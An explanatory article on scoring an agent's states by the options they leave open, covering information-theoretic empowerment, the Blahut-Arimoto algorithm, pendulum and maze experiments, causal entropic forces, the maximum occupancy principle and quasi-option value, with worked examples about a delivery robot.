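# Scoring states by the options they leave open: empowerment, value functions and limited knowledge

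## What does it mean to score a state by the options it leaves open?

An agent's open options, or optionality, are the different futures it could still bring about from its current state. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. An options score is any number that rates a state by its open options. Researchers use these scores to explain or produce sensible behavior in agents that have no particular goal. The best-known score is empowerment, which measures in bits how much information an agent can send through its actions to its own later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005).

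### A fork with nothing to fetch

A small delivery robot is at a fork in a corridor. To the west is a cupboard with no other way out. To the east is a junction with three more doors, which lead to a kitchen, a workshop and a charging dock, all dead ends. At each step the robot can move to a neighbouring place or stay where it is. It has no errand yet. Most people would send it east to wait, even though the junction itself has nothing anyone wants, because the robot can get to more places from there.

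How many more depends on how far ahead one looks. There are six places in all, counting the fork and the spot where the robot stands.

| Places within reach | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the junction | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| From the cupboard | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| From the cupboard, if its door latches behind the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of steps is called the score's horizon. With a horizon of one or two steps, the junction scores much higher than the cupboard. At three steps the difference disappears, because the robot can reach everything from either starting point, so a longer horizon does not always distinguish states better. If the cupboard door latches with the robot inside, a longer horizon does not raise the cupboard's score.

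### Reward, value and planning

The usual vocabulary for such choices comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from rewards. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, including where it is and whether a door has latched behind it. Its actions are the moves it can make in that state. A policy is its rule for choosing among them, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A reward is a number the robot receives after a step, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

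Suppose the robot receives 10 for reaching the charging dock, where its run ends, and 0 for every other step. Agents commonly discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.9 and the robot's policy is to take the shortest route to the dock, it can expect 10 from the junction, since the dock is its next stop, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the fork. From the cupboard, if the door opens from the inside, it can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. These totals are the values of the three states under that policy. A value function is the agent's stored estimate of them, which it can use without working out the route again.

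Someone has to work out the route the first time, or find it by chance. A robot that plans has a world model, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Here, a floor plan and the rule that going through a door puts the robot on the other side would be enough. The robot's planner tries out courses of action in the world model and compares where they lead, without the robot having to move.

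Without the reward at the dock, every value drops to zero. The planner can still predict where each door leads, but it has no grounds for preferring one to another. An options score supplies those grounds if the robot treats it as an intrinsic reward, one computed from the robot's own situation and not from success at an outside task. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought something of this kind, a utility function that would apply to any agent with sensors and the means to act. A utility function is a rule for which situations a system should prefer, and designers normally have to write a new one for each system and task.

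### Counting results instead of actions

The simplest way to score an agent's options would be to count its actions. Klyubin and colleagues considered this but objected that different actions can lead to the same result, and the same action can lead to different results. They point out that an agent with a hundred actions has no control over the world if the results all look the same to it. An agent has two options if it can reliably produce two states and tell them apart.

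They measured this using information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. A light switch illustrates how the measure works.

Begin with the lamp alone. Its entropy is the uncertainty of someone who has to guess whether it is on. Where p(y) is the probability of each condition y of the lamp, the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If the lamp is on nine times in ten, its entropy is about 0.47 bits because a guess of "on" will usually be right, and if it never lights, its entropy is zero.

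Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the switch X and the lamp Y,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains, on average, once one knows the position of the switch. Let someone set the switch up or down with equal probability. If the switch works, the lamp's entropy is 1 bit and knowing the switch removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut and the lamp stays dark, there was no uncertainty to remove, and the mutual information is 0 bits. It is also 0 if the wire is cut and a neighbour turns the lamp on and off at random. The lamp then has a full bit of entropy, but the switch accounts for none of it. A varied future is therefore no evidence of open options, since the variety may owe nothing to the agent.

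A switch with a loose contact falls between the two extremes. If the lamp does the opposite of what the switch is set to one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain after one has looked at the switch, and the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. An unreliable option still adds to the score, but less than a reliable one does.

Mutual information is an awkward measure of control for two reasons. First, it depends on how often the agent uses each action, so a working light switch that everybody leaves up carries 0 bits, although anyone could use it. Second, it is symmetric. The lamp carries as much information about the switch as the switch does about the lamp, so the measure doesn't show what causes what. Empowerment deals with both problems by assuming that the agent can set its actions freely and taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of use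 would give. Klyubin and colleagues therefore describe it as a measure of what an agent could do in principle, which in general differs from what it does.

The score also depends on which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning the page of a book with the left hand or the right. Someone who looks only at the page sees the same result both times, but the reader sees and feels a different hand move. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, he will never know that he has this control. They therefore define the results of an agent's actions entirely by what the agent itself perceives, regardless of how much control an all-seeing observer would credit it with. This makes the score easier to define for any agent but ties it to the agent's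 senses, so a robot that cannot see whether the kitchen light is on gets no credit for being able to switch it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who write about open options tend to shift between three claims. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that open options are useful as a means. Suppose someone is about to name one of the six places, each equally likely, and the robot will have one step to get there. It succeeds five times in six from the junction but only twice in six from the cupboard. Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves available, because positions with more moves are better on average. They also saw it in the sugar a bacterium needs, a chimpanzee's high status in its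 group and a person's money in the bank, each of which lets its holder do more.

However, scoring by open options helps only when the agent does not know what it will want, or when its possible wants are spread over many outcomes. If nine calls in ten are for something in the cupboard, the robot should wait there. Klyubin and colleagues accordingly offer their advice as a rule of thumb for someone who does not know what to do, all else being equal.

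A further claim is that one can build an agent to seek open options as an intrinsic reward, which can be tested by building one. Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) collects several successes from earlier research. Artificial agents driven only by approximations or variants of empowerment moved to the centres of rooms and mazes, and in simple grid worlds they used keys, blocked lava and escaped predators. Cannell adds that these worlds are simple and that the experiments often assume a known model of how the world responds. That is a large assumption, because an agent with such a model does not have to learn what its actions do.

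The strongest claim is that an agent's brain or program computes its open options and acts on the result. Behaviour alone is poor evidence for this. If the delivery robot has a single fixed rule, never to enter a room whose door latches, it will stay out of the cupboard. An observer who counts the places it can reach will find that it protects its options, even though nothing inside the robot counts them. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that a designer could calculate empowerment from outside and use it to select among evolving agents. They wrote that an agent bred this way "would just behave as though it maximizes empowerment", without computing it.

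Under what Christoph Salge and colleagues named the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which Cannell quotes, natural evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. The words "as if" matter because a collection of fixed rules that produced this behaviour would satisfy the hypothesis. Cannell goes much further and calls learning driven by empowerment the clear primary driver of human intelligence. For that to be true, something in the brain has to estimate empowerment, or a workable stand-in for it, early in life.

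### What the score requires the agent to know

Jacob Cannell runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI safety on the online forum LessWrong. In November 2022, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, replied to his post with *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Byrnes agreed that people learn to keep their options open because doing so is useful for many ends. But he questioned whether a drive towards empowerment could be innate, because agents are not omniscient and an infant cannot realistically calculate which actions will empower it. Cannell answered that an agent doesn't need to be omniscient because it makes its estimate from whatever it currently knows.

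The disagreement goes back to the original papers. Klyubin and colleagues presented empowerment as a "local" function, one that requires neither an infinitely long history of experience nor global knowledge about the world. They also listed as an advantage that an agent that estimated its own empowerment would know which actions lead to which situations, and could use that knowledge for ordinary planning. But the agent needs that knowledge to estimate its empowerment in the first place. The robot can score the junction without a map of the city, but it must know what would follow from every course of action within its horizon, and how reliably.

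An options score concerns possible futures, most of which will never happen. What must an agent know to compute the score, and how much worse does the agent do if it gets the score wrong?

The delivery robot gives a first example of how unequal the losses from different mistakes can be. Suppose the reward of 10 is back at the dock, but the robot has to choose where to wait before anyone tells it about the reward. Its floor plan shows doors but no latches. If it wrongly believes that the cupboard door latches, it stays out and loses only whatever use the cupboard might have been. It may also never discover the mistake, because it never tries the door. If it wrongly believes that the door opens from the inside, it can lose everything. On the plan, the cupboard and the junction both score six places at a horizon of three steps, so the robot chooses between them at random. Half the time it enters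 the cupboard, expecting a state that will be worth 8.1 once the reward is known, but the state is actually worth 0.

To avoid this, the robot would have needed to know about the latch, but not to foresee the errand, the reward, or anything else about how the day would turn out.

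## How are open options measured when the agent knows how its world works?

Suppose the delivery robot's floor plan is now complete, including the latches. The robot can work out the possible results of any course of action and how likely each one is, but it still needs a rule for turning this knowledge into a number. Klyubin and colleagues found one by treating the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor reading as the output.

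### From actions to sensor readings

The message going in is a sequence of n actions, which the agent fixes before taking the first, and the message coming out is the sensor reading after the last action. The channel is everything in between, such as walls, latches and other people. A table of probabilities p(s′|a) describes the channel completely, with a row for each action sequence a and a column for each reading s′. The probabilities depend on the agent's starting state.

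Let p(a) be the probability with which the agent uses each sequence. The mutual information between sequence and reading is

I(A;S′) = Σ p(a) Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)],

where the first sum runs over sequences, the second over readings, and p(s′) is the overall probability of a reading, averaged over the sequences in use. The n-step empowerment of the starting state is the highest value this quantity can reach while the table stays as it is:

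E = max over p(a) of I(A;S′).

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity.

In a world without chance, the formula reduces to counting the possible readings. Each sequence leads to exactly one reading, so knowing the sequence removes all doubt about the reading, and the mutual information equals the reading's entropy. This entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N possible readings are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by picking one sequence for each reading and using the picked sequences equally often.

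On an endless square grid, an agent can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. The 5 × 5 = 25 possible sequences of two actions lead to only 13 cells: the starting cell, its four neighbours, the four cells diagonally next to it, and the four that are two cells away in a straight line. The agent's two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In the corner of a walled grid, where a move into the wall leaves the agent where it was, the same 25 sequences lead to only 6 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. For n steps on the endless grid, Klyubin and colleagues give the formula log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

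The maximum in the definition matters even here. Five of the 25 sequences bring the agent back to its starting cell, while only one takes it two cells north. If the agent used all 25 equally often, it would visit the 13 cells unequally, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits instead of the maximum of 3.70.

The gap can become much wider. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe a world of three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can never leave. From one of the other two states, the agent's two actions have different results. Over five steps the agent has 32 possible action sequences, but many of them end in the trap. If the agent uses all 32 equally often, the mutual information is equivalent to 1.14 perfectly reliable options. The capacity stays at 2 options at every horizon, because the maximisation gives the trap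 no extra weight when many sequences lead to it.

Counting outcomes this way treats them all as equal, so a cell with a charging dock adds no more than an empty one. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, accounts for what outcomes are worth by averaging what an optimal agent could obtain from a state over many possible goals.

### Unreliable actions

Counting outcomes no longer works when actions have noisy effects. The two-way switch that fails one time in ten carries 0.53 bits if an agent uses both positions equally often. This is the capacity, the most that any pattern of use can achieve, because the switch is equally unreliable in both positions and equal use maximizes the lamp's entropy. If the agent put the switch up nine times in ten, the mutual information would be only 0.21 bits. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent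 can bring about. For this switch, that number is 2 to the power 0.53, or about 1.44.

The best pattern of use was easy to guess for the switch because the switch is symmetrical. Now suppose the robot has a push button beside a dark lamp instead. Pressing the button lights the lamp nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. If the robot doesn't press it, the lamp always stays dark. Pressing and not pressing equally often is no longer quite the best pattern, because only pressing has an uncertain result.

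For cases like this, researchers use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, an iterative method that dates from 1972. It goes as follows:

1. Give every sequence the same probability.
2. Average the rows of the table with these probabilities, which gives the overall probability p(s′) of each reading.
3. For each sequence, calculate how far its own row departs from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)].
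4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities and take Σ p(a) d(a) as the estimate of the capacity. If it has changed by less than a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise return to step 4.

A sequence gains probability if its results differ from the usual ones. With the push button, the first average is 0.45 for a lit lamp and 0.55 for a dark one. The departure d is 0.65 bits for pressing and 0.86 for leaving the button alone, which multiplies their probabilities by 1.57 and 1.82. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.464 and 0.536. The estimate rises from 0.758 to 0.763 bits in this round and then barely changes, while the probability of pressing settles at about 0.456.

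In an example from Jung and colleagues, the algorithm makes a larger correction. An agent has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had next to no choice. In the first round, the algorithm multiplies the odd action's probability by 100 and each of the others by 1.01, then rescales them to sum to 1. The odd action now has half of the probability and the other 99 share the rest. This raises the score to 1 bit, which is right for an agent that can choose between two results.

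### The price of looking further ahead

The number of rows in the table is the number of actions raised to the power n. For an agent with five actions on the open grid, this is what happens as the horizon lengthens:

| Horizon (steps) | Sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
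| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

Without noise, a program can avoid the growth in the second column by keeping a list of the cells the agent might have reached and extending it one step at a time. After ten steps, the list has at most 221 entries. With noise, each sequence may produce its own spread of results, and the algorithm has to compare every row with the average of all the others. When outcomes are continuous, the program also has to sample them. According to Jung and colleagues, the number of operations in each round scales with the square of the number of sequences, multiplied by the number of samples per sequence. That is about 3 million operations for 125 sequences and 200 samples each, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for ten steps of five actions. An agent that compares five possible next states has to do the calculation for each of them.

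For this reason, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) reserves exact calculation for small discrete systems. Jung and colleagues lengthened their horizon by holding each action constant for several ticks of the simulation. This covers more time with the same number of sequences but leaves out every plan that switches actions during those ticks.

### Mazes and taxis

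Klyubin and colleagues used the deterministic version to calculate the empowerment of every cell in a 10 × 10 maze, with walls between some cells, at four horizons. The agent could move in four directions and sense its position.

| Horizon (steps) | Lowest score (bits) | Highest score (bits) | Cells within reach, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
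| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

They then compared the ten-step map with a standard measure of how well placed a cell is, the average length of the shortest routes from it to every other cell. Cells with short average routes tended to have high empowerment. This is some evidence that a score with a limited horizon can pick out well-connected places, although ten steps is a long horizon in this maze, where the best cell is within ten steps of 85 of the 100 cells. The experiment did not test behaviour, since no agent used the maps to navigate.

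If a predator entered the maze, empowerment and average distance would diverge, because average distance doesn't reflect danger. Klyubin and colleagues suggest assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, so its empowerment falls to zero. A sequence of actions that leads past the predator would then add little to the empowerment score.

Jung and colleagues tested a more complex noisy grid, in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four stands and takes the passenger to another. The grid has 5 × 5 cells. Each state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the passenger's destination, which gives 500 states. The taxi has six actions, and its moves have a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Its three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it rose around the stand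 where a passenger was waiting and, with the passenger on board, around the destination.

A programmer would mark these places as subgoals if the task were to deliver passengers, although the calculation included no such task. They score well because picking up or dropping off a passenger changes something that the taxi cannot change elsewhere. However, a successful delivery also starts a new episode and puts the taxi back in the centre. The score counts this programmed reset as something the taxi can do, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the jump accounts for part of the rise at the destination.

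### Pendulums

The best-known demonstrations with physical systems involve a pole that hangs from a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The motor has to swing the pole back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. In their first set of experiments, Jung and colleagues gave the agent the true equations of motion, while in a second set it had to learn them. At each moment, the agent with the true equations calculated where each of five motor settings would take the pole next. It then worked out the three-step empowerment of each resulting state from the 125 possible sequences of three settings, and chose the setting that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

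The empowerment agent, which looked only three actions ahead, swung the pole up and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues also worked out the best possible behaviour for an agent with the explicit goal of getting the pole upright as fast as possible, and the two agents behaved nearly the same way.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, explain why it works. They assume that the agent's actions are weak, so that doubling an action roughly doubles its effect on the later state. The capacity then has a formula that does not require a list of sequences:

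E = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to a fixed amount of effort P.

Each i is a direction in which the agent can push the system, ρᵢ measures how strongly the later state responds to a push in that direction, and σᵢ is the share of its effort the agent puts into that direction. (The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) So empowerment is high wherever the system is sensitive to the agent's actions. An upright pole is very sensitive, because a tiny push determines which way it falls and gravity magnifies the difference. When the pole hangs down, gravity cancels the same push.

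Tiomkin and colleagues' pendulum, with a horizon of half a second and a torque of at most 1 newton metre, reached the upright position after about 13 seconds and stayed there with very small corrections. The same method balanced a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two halves.

Jung and colleagues had also tried harder systems. A simulated bicycle, which counted as fallen when it leaned more than 12 degrees, stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. Many of the failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. In one failure that was avoidable, the bicycle started with no lean and fell when tipping to one side at 20 degrees per second, though it stayed up when tipping to the other side at the same speed. Sampling error in the empowerment estimate caused the fall, and with more samples the agent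 balanced the bicycle both times. They also tested an acrobot, a two-part robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and can bend only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and held it.

However, Jung and colleagues supplied the balancing part of the handstand themselves. Full force in either direction was enough to swing the acrobot up but not to balance it, so they added a third action, a ready-made controller they had derived for the handstand position. The agent still had to discover when that action was useful.

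These results also call for caution because, in all these tasks, the state that people want happens to be the one where small pushes have the largest effects. Jung and colleagues say that empowerment is particularly well suited to problems in which the agent must keep a system "alive", the kind they tested. If someone wanted the pole to hang still, an agent that maximised empowerment would do the opposite.

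### What the designer has to choose

The definition contains no goal, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the table, and the choice of sensors can change the result. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the open grid and calculated five-step empowerment, which is 5.93 bits (61 cells) without a box. When the box could not move, it blocked some paths, and the score fell slightly near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. When the agent could push the box and its sensor reported the box's position, the score rose near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose among 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but its sensor reported only the agent's position, the score was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box.

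In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues kept the agent's movements fixed and let an evolutionary search design its sensor on a grid with a signal source in the middle. Each sensor sampled the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and reported which point had the strongest signal. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, so its empowerment would have been 5.36 bits if it could tell them all apart. With the best sensor evolved at the source, its empowerment was 4.32 bits, the most that 20 different readings allow. With the best sensor evolved 20 cells east and 20 cells north of the source, it was 2.81 bits, or seven distinguishable results. The agent could move just as freely in both places. An agent that can alter its own sensors can therefore raise its score without gaining any power over the world.

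More recent work often makes this choice explicit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes the sensor as a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Takahashi and Hayashi distinguish "observation empowerment", measured at the agent's sensor, from "state empowerment", measured at the full state of the world. They recommend that anyone who reports state empowerment say so.

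The designer also decides whether to count only the last reading or the whole series. Klyubin and colleagues use the last reading for simplicity but note that the whole series could be used instead. On the open grid, the positions after the first and second steps together reveal which two actions the agent took, so all 25 sequences count as different and the score rises from 3.70 bits to 4.64. This is the maximum, since *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that no agent can score more than T log₂ |A| over T steps with |A| actions.

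That ceiling belongs to closed-loop empowerment, in which the agent can see the result of each action before choosing the next. The original version is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all its actions in advance. In the push button example, suppose the robot has two steps and a press also turns a lit lamp off nine times in ten. If the robot must fix both actions in advance, pressing twice leaves the lamp lit only 18% of the time, because the second press usually undoes the first. It does best by choosing between one press and none, so its score remains 0.76 bits. If it can look first, it presses again only when the lamp is still dark, which leaves the lamp lit 99% of the time and raises its score to about 0.96 bits. An open-loop score therefore undervalues places where an agent can correct its mistakes.

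Resolution becomes a problem when outcomes are continuous. An arm that can stop anywhere along a metre of rail has infinitely many possible positions, and Takahashi and Hayashi warn that without noise the capacity may be infinite. With a finite list of actions, the capacity stays finite but becomes uninformative. Jung and colleagues note that if every action sequence leads to a different state, however small the difference, every starting state gets the maximum score, which would be 6.97 bits for their 125 sequences. They therefore added random noise to the simulated movements, so that results closer together than the noise could not be told apart.

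The amount of blur can change which state scores higher. Suppose from one position the arm can reach three spots 20 centimetres apart, and from another it can reach ten spots a millimetre apart. With a sensor that cannot distinguish points within a centimetre of each other, the first position offers three results and the second only one. With a sensor that distinguishes single millimetres, the first still offers three, but the second offers ten. Neither sensor is wrong, so the designer has to decide which differences matter.

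Horizon, resolution and the length of a simulation step also affect one another. A short horizon leaves the results close together, so the noise has to be lower. Jung and colleagues say they had no systematic way to set these numbers and found them by trial and error for each system. This weakens the claim that empowerment needs no tuning for the task, since a designer who adjusts the settings until the pole stands up has used knowledge of the goal.

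### Varied futures without control

Other researchers have tried to score states by the variety of futures ahead, whether or not the agent's actions account for it. Suppose a slot machine gives one of eight equally likely results. The entropy of the outcome is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. But a player who must pull the lever, and can choose only which hand to use, has no empowerment over the result. Both hands give the same probabilities, so the ratio p(s′|a)/p(s′) is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, however the player chooses between them. If the player can also decline to play, and sees that nothing has happened, empowerment is 1 bit, because the player can choose whether to pull.

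Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a theory of this kind in the language of physics. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths. If S(x, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system could follow from state x during a time τ, the force is

F = T ∇S(x, τ),

where ∇S points in the direction in which this entropy increases fastest and T sets the strength of the push. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of moving animals, explains that it gives every available future path the same probability. It thus says nothing about which paths the agent could select.

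In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the force produced behaviour that they compared to tool use and social cooperation. It also held a pendulum upright on a sliding pivot. *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (Hewitt, 2013) reported that the pendulum had a greater variety of options for its future motion in that position. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that their results pointed to a general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour.

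Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the force is zero if time moves in discrete steps and the random disturbances are the same in every state. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If every step adds the same amount wherever the system is, all starting points have the same total, so it increases in no direction. For continuous time, Kappen found the description incomplete because the entropy then depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified, but he allowed that the reported forces might arise in that case. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of accessible future paths "only partially true".

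Tiomkin and colleagues later built a "kicked" variant that measures control more closely. The agent chooses only the first action, and the score measures how much that action affects the whole path that follows, leaving out any variety the agent did not cause. With this score, their pendulum was upright after about 10 seconds.

### Occupying as many paths as possible

The maximum occupancy principle also values variety, but it keeps the agent's choices separate from chance. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) introduce it in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. They propose that the goal of behaviour is to take as many different paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means to keep moving.

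At each step the agent receives an intrinsic reward with two parts. One is the entropy H(A|s) of its own choice of action in state s, weighted by α. The other is the entropy H(S′|s,a) of the next state after it has chosen action a, weighted by β. The second part is pure chance from the agent's point of view. The value V(s) of a state is the total of these rewards over the future, with a discount factor γ for each step of delay. When the agent acts in the best way, its value satisfies

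V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp { [β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)] / α },

where the outer sum runs over the available actions and the inner one over the next states. The equation is recursive, since the value of each state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that it has exactly one solution and that a program can find it by starting with arbitrary values and applying the equation repeatedly.

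In the delivery robot's corridor, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the junction has a value of about 11.6 nats and the cupboard about 10.5. Three-step empowerment could not distinguish the two places, but the junction has the higher value here because the robot has more actions to choose from at every step. If the cupboard latches behind the robot, only one action remains, so the choice has no entropy and the value is 0. For the same reason, an agent that follows the principle avoids death without being instructed to survive.

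However, the principle counts actions even if they achieve nothing. If the latched cupboard contained five unconnected buttons, and pressing one of them were all the robot could do, the equation would give this state a value of ln 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 16.1 nats. That is more than the junction's value in the original corridor, even though the state's empowerment would be zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a variant that removes the preference for states with many actions by measuring how far the agent departs from a default way of acting. They reject it because that preference is part of what they want. The designer's list of actions therefore matters as much here as the choice of sensors does for empowerment.

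When the weight β is 0, the slot machine's random results add nothing to the reward for pulling the lever, but when β is 1, each pull adds the full entropy of the outcome, 2.08 nats (3 bits). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a similar source of randomness in a grid of four rooms. In one room, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell whatever action it chose. Agents with a larger β spent more time there. But the agents also had to find food to stay alive, which was hard when they could not control their movement, and those that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time in that room.

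Without the noisy room and with β = 0, the agent visited all four rooms and went almost straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, despite occasional random actions. In another test, the occupancy agent lured a predator away from food by circling an obstacle in both directions about equally often, whereas an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its rotations.

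Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their principle with empowerment. In the four rooms, an empowerment agent with a horizon of five steps moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In a simulation of a cart with a pole that could lean up to 36 degrees, an empowerment agent with a horizon of three steps kept the pole nearly vertical, while the occupancy agent let it swing widely from side to side. They conclude that empowerment produces predictable behaviour with little variety.

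But the agents differed in how they planned as well as in what they maximized. The empowerment agents looked only a few steps ahead and moved to the nearby state with the highest score, while the occupancy agents planned for all the rewards they would collect later. Some of the difference between them may come from the planning, and an agent could also plan for the sum of its future empowerment scores.

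## Why score options separately if a value function can already count them?

An agent has to go through one of two doors. Door A leads to a prize worth 6. Door B leads to a room with two prizes, and the agent may take one. Each is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, independently of the other, and once in the room the agent sees both values before it picks a prize.

Door B is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 on average, because the agent can take a 10 unless both prizes are worth 0, which happens one time in four. Door B may look like the worse choice because either prize alone is worth only 5 on average. Being able to choose between the two adds the other 2.5.

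A correct value function already includes the 2.5. It gives each situation the value of the best action available there, then averages over the situations that might arise. Door B leads to four equally likely situations with best results of 10, 10, 10 and 0, which average 7.5. The agent therefore picks the better door without any instruction to prefer states with more options.

### Paying for the same option twice

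If the prize behind door A rises to 8, the agent should choose door A, since door B is worth only 7.5 on average. But if a designer has added a bonus of 1 for the extra option behind door B, that door scores 8.5, so the agent picks it and loses 0.5 on average. The agent makes the same mistake whenever door A is worth between 7.5 and 8.5, because the bonus counts an option that the 7.5 already includes.

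A better-chosen bonus would not solve the problem, because the number of options does not determine what they are worth. Their worth also depends on how the prizes are related and on what the agent learns before it has to choose:

| The two prizes are | Value of door B if the agent sees them first | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| always equal | 5 | 5 |
| independent | 7.5 | 5 |
| always opposite | 10 | 5 |

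The agent has the same two options in all six cases. If it can tell the prizes apart, its empowerment over which one it gets is 1 bit in each case.

Adding more prizes makes the mismatch worse. With n independent prizes in view, door B is worth 10 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is 8.75 for three prizes, about 9.7 for five, and never more than 10. A bonus of 1 per extra option grows without limit as n increases, and so does log₂ n.

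### Decisions that nobody can undo

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related point in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop wild land when its future worth is uncertain. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but nobody can turn a developed site back into wilderness.

In the two-door example, developing now brings 6. Waiting lets the owner choose between two uses after learning what each is worth. The owner will value waiting at only 5, and so build, if they replace each uncertain use with its average. Taking the coming information into account raises that value to 7.5, which makes waiting the better choice. Economists call the difference of 2.5 between the two estimates quasi-option value, and Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for someone who does not mind risk. In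 the same year, Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed that planners who substitute averages for uncertain quantities choose the irreversible course too often, which he called the irreversibility effect.

Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that left out future learning, so it adds nothing to a calculation that already included that learning. It is also zero if nothing will be learned in time, in which case waiting is worth only 5 and the owner should build.

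### What a value function can leave out

A separate options score can help when the value function is incomplete. The most obvious gap is a goal the agent does not have yet, like the delivery robot's errand before anyone names it. If the designer can list the possible errands and their probabilities, the robot does not need a separate score. It can treat "the kitchen errand has arrived" as another possible situation and calculate values as usual. Without such a list, the problem is harder, because counting options then means counting some that nobody will ever want.

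The planner can also miss the value of options by stopping too early. Suppose it looks through door B but stops before the agent sees the prizes. It has to estimate the room's value, and if it uses the average prize, it compares 5 with the original 6 and picks door A. An options bonus corrects this. A bonus of 1 produces a tie, and a bonus of 2.5 gives the room its correct value, 7.5. With 8 behind door A, the bonus of 2.5 still leads to the right choice, since 7.5 is less than 8. The same bonus would be a mistake in a planner that looked one step further, because that planner would already count the options. The need to stop early may explain why counting moves helps Othello players, who cannot follow most positions to the end of the game.

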